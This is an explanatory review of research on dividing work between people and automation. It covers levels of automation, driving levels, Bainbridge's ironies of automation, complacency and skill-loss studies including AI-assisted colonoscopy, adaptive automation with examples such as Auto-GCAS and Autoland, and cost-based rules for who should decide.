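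Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that more detail would help. They had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control and had found human factors models of little use for predicting the results. They found that only four of the 18 experiments pooled in a 2014 analysis of levels of automation had used anyone other than students, and they added an experiment of their own with licensed nuclear operators. Routine performance rose with the level of automation in one of these five experiments, fell in another and had no consistent relationship with it in the other three.

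Five experiments on very different tasks are too few to show that levels of automation have no effect in complex work. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation varied consistently with the level. But they make a convincing narrower point, that designers should not rely on predictions based on students with a few hours of training when they design a control room. They accepted that levels might support useful predictions about simple work.

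They also gave an example from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, the software architect Clinton Chapman said that a group working on automated drilling had been reviewing the levels for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody said yes. A show of hands is weak evidence of whether the levels are useful, but these people had tried to use them.

Kaber defended the levels partly on practical grounds. He called them "handy" and argued that researchers should not discard the best aid they had to offer designers until they had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of a replacement does not improve a poor prediction. Kaber also suggested that the modelling of levels was still in its infancy. They replied that it was "a 65-year old infancy", counting from the 1951 Fitts report, whose four roles for the operator form a rough scale.

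Wickens, who co-authored the 2000 model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying or elaborating a model that combines stages and levels into one "degree of automation". Under this measure, automating a later stage counts as more automation than automating an earlier one. System B would therefore have a higher degree of automation than System A, even though their totals are equal. This matches the intuition that a computer that gives orders has taken over more than one that raises an alarm.

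But each refinement makes the scheme harder to use. Jamieson and Skraaning considered giving every stage or device its own scale and letting the levels change with circumstances. They feared that researchers would then describe each system individually instead of making general predictions.

In his contribution to the special issue, Sheridan went further than most of the critics in one respect, arguing that a science of function allocation for system design might be unachievable and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. This is hard to reconcile with the "objective basis" of the 2000 paper. The levels and stages are still useful for telling an engineer precisely what a proposed system would do, but a team has to test the system with operators to find out how they would perform with it.

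### The driving levels

The car industry adopted a scale while researchers were arguing over theirs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its J3016 standard in 2014 and has since revised it. The US road safety agency adopted the standard's six levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
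| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

J3016 is more specific than the 1978 scale because it covers only driving and names the functions that pass from driver to car. The steps are still unequal. A car might follow its lane and keep its distance in the same way at levels 2 and 3, but the driver has to watch the road only at level 2. A higher level is not necessarily more useful, since a level 4 shuttle might work only on one campus, while a level 2 car can help its driver on motorways across a continent.

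The standard leaves much unallocated. The driving task it divides does not include choosing the destination. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version also excluded emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on a car's speed or steering. The levels do not determine who is legally responsible for a crash, or what a manufacturer must do to keep a level 2 driver attentive. Kaber thought the person should have a larger role at level 3 than the standard specified, including in navigation and monitoring the surroundings.

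The level also applies to the system in use at the time, so a car's level can change during a trip. A driver may start at level 0 in a side street, switch on level 2 on the motorway and return to level 0 at the exit, and his duties change each time. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from MIT's AgeLab, reports that consumers are often confused about what the available systems can do. It proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would make it clear to a level 2 driver that he is still driving. Level 3 fits neither word well, because the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive when the system signals.

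Young and Stanton would avoid intermediate levels of automation. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, engineers should keep the person in control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then automate it fully. They argue that people come to rely on a machine that almost always works and are not ready when it fails. They make exceptions for devices such as traction control, which handle small tasks that a driver does without much conscious thought or could not do at all.

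No one requires perfect reliability of human drivers, and waiting for it in automated vehicles could lead to more deaths. Young and Stanton cite models in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. A designer could accept imperfect automation and still skip the levels at which a person has to take over when the machine fails.

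In the meantime, they would use the technology to inform the driver. The sensors in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front, could instead tell the driver how far away that car is and how fast the gap is closing. Young and Stanton say that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems", but their proposal automates the first two stages of the 2000 model and leaves the last two to the driver, much as System A does for the controller.

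## What happens to the person who keeps the remaining tasks?

Forty years before Young and Stanton, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who rely on automation may not be ready when it fails. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She criticized designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automate everything they can. The operator gets whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Critics call this *leftover allocation*. With this approach, nobody checks whether a person can do the leftover tasks well, or whether they add up to a sensible job.

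In the runway example, such a designer might have a computer detect conflicts, predict the paths, apply the standard remedies and send the messages. The controller would watch the computer and deal with the conflicts that no standard remedy fits. On most days the controller would have less work, but Bainbridge argued that the work would be harder when it came.

### Why the leftovers get harder

The operator of an automated plant has to notice when the automation goes wrong, then take over or call somebody who can. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too much and sends the output swinging around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a machine may now make the same mistakes. When the readings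 start to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged his own correction.

Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by acting and seeing what happens. They recall it quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

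Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and has to make his first decisions with very little information.

When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. He therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but he is out of practice because of the automation and has several new jobs to do because of the failure.

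The operator cannot avoid this trouble just by watching closely. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. The designer therefore has to add an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log, as in the ventilation example, may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

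Her most serious objection is that the company installed the computer because it makes the decisions better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure the computer decides well. If the computer weighs more information than he can, and faster, he can't follow its reasoning as it happens. He can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and the company automated the decision because it did not trust his judgment. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

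This last step does not hold as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. An air traffic controller can see that two aircraft are getting too close without being able to compute their flight paths as accurately as a computer. The argument is much stronger where a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late, as can happen when programmers review AI-written code.

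Bainbridge supported some steps in her argument with experiments and others with reasoning or examples. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since monitoring gave them no chance to acquire or keep the skills the job demanded.

Human factors researchers later called the combined loss of awareness and skill the *out-of-the-loop problem*. A person can lose track of the traffic in a few minutes but may take months to forget how to direct it. Most laboratory experiments are too short to test Bainbridge's argument about skill loss, so they mainly concern attention and awareness.

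### How people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check a machine less as they get used to it. Forty participants flew a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. Participants had to notice the malfunctions that the system missed.

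For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the alternating one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and described the result as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

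Participants who had nothing to do but monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. People in this experiment were therefore capable of monitoring, but when they also had two other jobs, they seem to have spent their attention on the work that no machine was doing for them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives attention a central role in complacency.

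A busy person has good reason to look less often at something that rarely needs attention, though the word "complacency" makes this sound like a fault of character. Whether the person looks too rarely depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a missed failure does. The result for monitoring alone does not refute Bainbridge, because the sessions ended after half an hour, about when Mackworth's watchkeepers were missing more signals, and a real plant may run for months between failures.

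### Awareness and recovery

An operator who notices a failure still has to recover from it. Endsley and Kiris studied this in the 1995 experiment for which they devised their five-level scale. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored rules, and then had it fail. Participants who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation, which left participants with more control, preserved awareness better than full automation.

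Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive information processing. In the runway example, a controller who chooses between two remedies has to work out where both aircraft are going, but one who watches a computer choose can see the same screen without working that out.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens and Manzey, combined 18 experiments to see whether the pattern held more widely. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, with a later stage or a higher level counting as a higher degree. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

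| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens and his colleagues called this the *lumberjack effect* because a taller tree falls harder. The results for workload and awareness were borderline, even with a test that looked for an effect only in the expected direction.

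The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that a controller whose computer only predicts a conflict will cope with a breakdown much better than one whose computer also chooses how to resolve it.

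But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both studies. The −0.90 is therefore a striking result from one research group, and other groups would have to repeat it before a designer could treat the line as a law. Results also varied widely between experiments. When Endsley and Kaber tested thirty people on a different task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to rise with automation (tau of +0.60), as did workload (+0.80), while performance after a breakdown hardly varied.

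Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how big it is. Few of the original articles had reported the sizes of their effects, so a designer can't use the 2014 analysis to estimate how many seconds a breakdown will add or how many errors it will cause. Without those estimates, it is hard to decide whether the trade is worth making. Suppose a more automated system gains one unit of benefit each time it works and fails once in 10,000 uses. The extra harm from each failure would have to be 9,999 units to cancel out the gains. A collision could easily do that much harm, but a short delay probably wouldn't.

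### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Four experiments in the 2014 analysis did not rely on students. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation broke down, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation. So in 2014 there was almost no evidence on whether a higher degree of automation makes professionals perform worse when it fails.

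*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures, and a computerised procedure system helped them test the equipment that relieves excess pressure. They worked without automation in one condition and with three different degrees of it in the others. At one point, a valve failed to close.

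The lumberjack effect implies that crews with more automation should have known less about the plant and handled the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they did not observe the expected effects on workload or fault handling. They concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues disagreed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* argues that the experiment made the wrong thing fail. A valve in the plant broke, but the procedure system kept working, and a crew with a good procedure system might well handle a broken valve better than a crew without one. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system itself give bad advice or stop working.

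This seems the most damaging of their objections. In the runway example, the distinction is between a pilot who ignores an instruction and a computer that sends the wrong one. More automation could help the controller with the first problem and hurt him with the second, so the two findings could both be correct.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked operators how important various readings were at a given moment, but not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure probably captured something useful, but general knowledge of the plant could have raised the scores.

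The experiment also had only eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions. If crews differed a lot from each other, it could have missed a real effect on how they handled the fault. Wickens and colleagues noted that the researchers had not reported the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Low power cannot explain why awareness rose, however, because that result was statistically significant and opposite to the prediction.

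The experiment had no measure of routine performance either, so it could not show a tradeoff between routine performance and performance when something goes wrong. Yet Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article listed a tau of 0 for routine performance in what appears to be the same experiment. It is unclear where that value came from, so it should be given little weight.

The operators' own opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better. They reported worse problems with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports less weight because the performance measures did not agree with them. That is defensible, since people can misjudge their own performance, but the performance measures are themselves in dispute. In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion.

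Expertise might still explain part of the difference from the student experiments, because licensed operators have years of training and students have only what they learned that morning. But Bainbridge had predicted that experienced people would cope for a while on skills they acquired earlier, so good results from today's operators do not show how their successors would do. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both beginners and experts become complacent.

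Realism could also matter. Crew members can share the monitoring and have procedures for checking each other's work, whereas most laboratory participants handle two or three tasks alone. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to make the same automation fail for experts and novices in the same simulator, then ask both groups what the plant was doing just before the failure. Until someone does that, the lumberjack effect is fairly well supported for simple tasks but unproven for professional crews.

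### Endoscopists without their assistant

Medicine has provided some evidence on the loss of skill, which happens more slowly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in one randomised trial of 685 patients, this assistance raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

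In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* AI before and after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* treats a preliminary version of these figures as a sign of possible deskilling.

The timing fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI. Patients who had unaided colonoscopies in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been busier, or something else at the centres may have changed. The doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort when the assistant was off, which would be bad for patients but would need a different remedy. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs testing, because it rests on a single study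 whose design cannot rule out these explanations.

A Norwegian team has since tested this more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

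| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last, but it did not. The 36.3 per cent overstates the lasting gain, because three inexperienced endoscopists with low detection rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (an odds ratio of 1.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced group the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

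The Polish fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both intervals. The Norwegian results therefore count against a loss as large as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different things. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and in the trial of 685 patients much of the benefit from AI was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors lose the habit of looking for the smallest growths, that loss could go undetected by the Norwegian measure.

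The trial also has other weaknesses as a refutation. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The 13 participants each performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few to forget a skill. They also knew that the trial would record their results after the AI was gone. The evidence so far is one observational study that suggests doctors lose skill and one prospective trial that found no loss. Neither followed people who had trained with AI from the beginning, who would be the better test of Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

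### What might help

Designers often respond to the out-of-the-loop problem by adding alarms. Bainbridge agreed that operators need an alarm to notice a rare event quickly, and sometimes an alarm on the alarm. But a large plant can produce so many flashing lights at once that they confuse the operators. She also wanted automation to fail obviously. An automatic controller can mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so it should report unusually large corrections as well as unusual results. These rules are sensible, though she argued for them mainly from cases and did not test them against alternatives.

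There is little evidence that better displays help. Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that clearly displaying what the automation was doing reduced the fall in performance, but they had too few experiments to conclude that displays are useless. Bainbridge suspected that a display could even be too good. People remember information better if they have to think about it, so an operator who takes everything in at a glance may learn less about the plant.

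Another approach lets the computer analyse the situation but leaves the choice of action to the person. This has the best experimental support of the remedies here, subject to the doubts about the 2014 analysis. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds a small experiment in which twelve professional pilots steered and monitored their instruments by hand while a computer helped them attack targets. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did the whole attack. Staying involved in one task apparently helped them with another, but the experiment did not test how they would recover from a failure.

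Onnasch and her colleagues found no level of automation below which a designer could improve routine performance without adding risk when the automation fails. Checking a computer can also take more work than the computer saves. Bainbridge described an experiment in which a system performed worse with a computer's help because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

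Training works better for some parts of the problem than for others. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from following a machine's bad advice or overlooking problems it fails to flag. Sánchez describes a more recent trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's errors. The training did not fully protect them, but it may have helped.

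The case for practising the work itself is stronger. Simulators can maintain operators' manual skills and let them experience rare events. They can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge wanted training to focus on general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The cost is ironic too, because the most reliable systems give operators the least practice on the job and so may need the most spending on training.

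If a plant is cheap and simple to shut down, designers can have the automation shut it down when something goes wrong, which gives the operator time to work out why. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight. When a failure develops within seconds, no human can respond in time, and Bainbridge argued that the automatic response must then be reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

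Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning came before the 1993 experiment, in which people checked a machine more carefully when its reliability kept changing, a result that seems to offer an easier way to keep them alert. She suggested letting the operator control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and told them to pay for a simulator instead.

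## Should the division change while the system runs?

Bainbridge proposed that operators run an automated plant by hand for part of each shift, so a person and a machine would perform the same function at different times. This is a simple form of the dynamic allocation that Hancock and Scallen proposed, also called *adaptive automation*.

The idea grew out of a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in cockpits at the University of Illinois. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, recounts that the investigators set out in the 1970s just to make the technology work, but then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The Fitts list did not help them decide who should do what, and often either the pilot or the computer could do the job acceptably. The engineer William Rouse later described the question this frustration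 raised: "Why should function, tasks, etc. be strictly allocated to only one performer?"

Critics had complained that the list did not help when a human and a machine could do a task equally well. Rouse saw such ties as an opportunity. If the controller and the computer can both send routine messages well enough, the job can go to whichever is less busy at the time.

The division of control in airliners already changes during flight. Pilots usually control both the direction and the height of the aircraft during take-off. In the climb they may hand control of the height to the automation, in the cruise they often hand over both, and for the descent they may take one back. If the allocation of these two functions had to stay fixed for the whole flight, only four designs would be possible, and Inagaki considers none of them practical.

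He does not count every transfer of a function between human and machine as adaptive. Suppose strong winds force a crew to land from the opposite direction, on a runway without equipment for automatic landing. The pilots must fly the approach by hand, over mountains and in a hurry. The function has moved because the machine can't perform it, and nobody considered whether the pilots had the capacity to take it on. An adaptive system would have a rule for moving functions that takes account of safety, performance or workload.

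### What could trigger a change

Designers have proposed several kinds of trigger. The examples in the table are invented, but the strengths and weaknesses come mostly from Inagaki's review.

| Trigger | Example for a controller | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A sixth aircraft joins the queue to land | Easy to detect | The same event strains one controller more than another |
| Performance | He answers pilots late | Measures something that matters | The system reacts after the trouble has started |
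| Physiological signal | His heart rate or pupil size changes | Works even when he is only watching | Sensors can be costly, unwelcome and too sensitive to brief changes |
| Model of the person | A program predicts that he will be overloaded in ten minutes | Can act early | A poor model acts at the wrong time |

Most of these are indirect ways of judging workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person within a band of "proper" workload, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much. The automation should therefore return work to the person when activity drops.

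Warships have used event triggers in a fairly simple form. A small set of rules determines how the Aegis combat system operates. In one mode, the crew controls everything. In another, the system prepares a weapon but a person must press the fire button. In a third, it defends the ship without waiting for the crew, because an attack may leave them too little time to act.

Performance triggers can respond faster than the table suggests if they are based on a secondary task. Busy people tend to let less urgent work slip first, so a decline in that task can warn of trouble in the main one. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, cites a 2002 study that used such measures to decide when to help air traffic controllers process information. He also describes laboratory systems that estimated people's engagement in a tracking task from their brainwaves and used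 the estimate to regulate that engagement.

### Ten minutes of manual work

Much of this research was about relieving an overloaded person. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) instead tested giving an automated task back to people who had stopped checking it properly.

The set-up resembled the 1993 experiment on complacency. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants had to notice failures of the automated system that monitored the engine readings. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and returned it to the automation. In another, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

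All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. One group then got the task back on a timetable, while in another only the people who needed it got it back. After ten minutes of manual work, both groups detected significantly more failures than before. A designer could therefore use the timetable without measuring anyone's performance, although this would also interrupt people who were already monitoring well.

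The participants had only about 40 minutes left after the manual period, so the experiment could not show how long the benefit lasts or how often a plant operator would need to take manual control. It also could not show whether doing the task helped by reminding people what a failure looks like, breaking the monotony, or suggesting that the engine mattered. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* concludes instead from the experiment that people cannot forget a fully automated task, because monitoring it becomes an extra task.

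### Who may order the switch?

Researchers usually call automation *adaptable* if the operator initiates the changes and *adaptive*, in a narrower sense, if the machine does. *What to Automate* (2013) points out that an ordinary autopilot is adaptable because the pilot can adjust it at any time.

The usual argument for letting the operator decide is that he is responsible for the result. Prinzel quotes a 1994 warning by Charles Billings and David Woods that adaptive automation was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to keep a flight safe. Rouse's practical objection was that the person who most needs help has the least attention to spare for arranging it, and that someone with time to instruct and watch the aid could probably do the task himself.

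The experiments that Inagaki reviews partly support both. In one from 1991, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task. Another, from 1993, showed a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation. But a 1994 experiment suggested that people benefited less from making the decision when their workload could change abruptly. In another study, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. A rule that relies on operators to ask for help may therefore work best when they are rested and can anticipate changes in workload.

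Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman tried to make it easier for an operator to ask a machine to do part of a job. Their "playbook" takes its name from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players, who have practised it, work out their own movements. An operator could call up a prepared plan and add as much detail as he wanted. An air traffic controller might tell the computer to land the aircraft that is short of fuel first and leave it to work out the headings and speeds, or he might specify the headings too. In this kind of *delegation*, the person decides each time how much of the job to hand over.

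Delegation lets the person's intentions guide the division of work, and he is less likely to be surprised by a change he ordered. But somebody has to write the plays beforehand, so they may not fit an emergency nobody imagined. Even a short command takes some attention, so Rouse's argument still applies when the person is overwhelmed.

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a compromise in which the machine changes the allocation by default and the operator can override it when he has time and sees a need. In a simulated robotic arm task, the researchers compared this hybrid with fixed, machine-ordered and operator-ordered allocation, and reported that it improved performance. The operator keeps a veto without having to manage every change, but the veto is of little use when he has no time to exercise it.

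### Taking the aircraft from the pilot

A fighter pilot may be unable to use a veto. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and knock the pilot unconscious, and a disoriented pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and an automatic system can prevent 98 per cent of them.

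The early version that Inagaki describes first warned the pilot to pull up. If he did not respond aggressively enough, the computer took control and pulled the aircraft up itself. This is level 6 on the 1978 scale, where the computer acts unless the person acts first. Defence Blog notes that the system now in service runs in the background and needs no action by the pilot, though he can override it.

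During tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) drew attention to a cockpit video of one rescue. In a recovery involving a student pilot, the computer began to pull up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the whole episode took just under 30 seconds, according to the military aviation blog Fighter Sweep. A dive from 17,000 feet could have reached the ground in about 15 seconds, and an unconscious pilot may take far longer than that to recover.

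Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 of the aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The manufacturer has an interest in a high count, and a rescue is harder to confirm if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a second later. But if the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, there is little doubt that the plane would have crashed. The US Navy is going to install the system on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

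Avoiding a crash into the ground is probably the easiest case for letting a machine take over. The computer is designed to do what the pilot wants, it has data on the aircraft's path, and it needs control for only a few seconds. Few functions have such a clear goal. A computer that took over landing decisions from an air traffic controller, for example, might have to choose between delaying many passengers and taking a small risk with one aircraft.

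A longer takeover is also harder for other people to interpret. In December 2025 a Beechcraft Super King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system took control, chose an airport near Denver, spoke to the tower and landed safely. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* calls this the system's first real-world use. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, the automatic message to air traffic control mentioned an incapacitated crew, although both pilots were conscious and had decided to let the system finish. At first, people on the ground did not know whether anyone on board could fly the aircraft.

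### What switching costs

Confusion about who is in control, or about what the machine is set to do, has caused fatal accidents with ordinary cockpit automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was following a command to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as the crew expected.

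At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the command correctly. When he pushed the controls to descend, the autopilot corrected for the push as it would for a disturbance, by steering more strongly upward, and he pushed harder in response.

Adaptive automation creates more occasions for such mistakes, because the allocation can change without an order from anyone on board. If the system takes over a function under one condition, and the operator confuses that condition with a slightly different one, he may expect help that does not come or find the computer doing his job. A rule that takes more factors into account may fit the situation better, but it is harder for the operator to predict.

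Somebody also has to manage the changes. Prinzel describes "clumsy" automation, which reduces the work when there is little to do and adds to it when the crew is busy. His example is a copilot who has to reprogram the flight computer during a descent, when he should be looking out for other aircraft. An adaptive system that requires approval for every change could easily have the same fault.

When an operator tells the computer what he intends to do, the two understand each other better, but experiments in the 1980s suggested that such exchanges can add to his workload. The computer could instead predict what he will do from a model of his behaviour. This saves him the effort, but it surprises him in a new way whenever the prediction is wrong.

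Frequent switching can be a problem in itself. In a 1995 experiment, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and excessively short cycles disrupted performance. A designer can reduce switching by having the machine take over at a high workload and hand the task back only when the workload has fallen well below the level at which it took over.

### Calculating who should decide

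Whether a switch is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how much better the person or the machine would do the job. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to calculate this for failure detection. The designer needs to know how likely a failure is, how often the person and the machine would each miss one or raise a false alarm, and how much benefit or harm would follow from each right or wrong decision. The designer then gives the job to whichever has the higher expected value.

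If we count only the costs of errors, the expected cost of each check is

*pmC* + (1 − *p*)*fD*

where *p* is the probability of a real failure, *m* the chance of missing it, *f* the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and *C* and *D* the costs of the two errors.

Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real conflict between aircraft. A computer misses 1 per cent of conflicts and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other checks. A controller misses 10 per cent but raises a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent. Over a million checks, the computer would miss 90 fewer conflicts but raise 14,985 more false alarms. The computer is therefore the better choice if a miss does more than about 167 times as much harm as a false alarm.

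A missed conflict could easily be that much worse if it led to a collision, but perhaps not if the pilots saw each other in time. The harm from each kind of error isn't fixed either. A controller who hears thousands of extra false alarms may start ignoring the computer, which would make its low rate of misses less useful.

The probabilities and consequences can also change from one second to the next, and the best allocation may change with them. Inagaki analysed a take-off in which an alarm indicates engine failure. The pilot should stop if the plane is below a certain speed. Above that speed, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so he should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. He has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and begin to act. The alarm might be false, and other events, such as a burst tyre, can feel like an engine failure.

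Under the assumptions of Inagaki's model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority to decide. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is well below the critical speed. The computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached that speed and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these two cases, the answer depends on the situation.

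Inagaki also considered leaving the decision with the pilot and replacing the message "Engine failure" with "Go" or "Abort", so that the pilot would not have to work out what the failure meant at that speed. When he and two colleagues tested this in an experiment, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did. Exactly when authority should pass still depends on estimates of how often pilots hesitate and how serious each mistake would be, and those are hard to make for such a rare event.

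### Passing on the difficult cases

*Learning to defer* applies a similar calculation to individual cases. A program that reads medical scans or looks for fraud either answers a case itself or passes it to a person. Its rule is to pass the case on when

*probability that the person is right* − *probability that the program is right* > *cost of asking*

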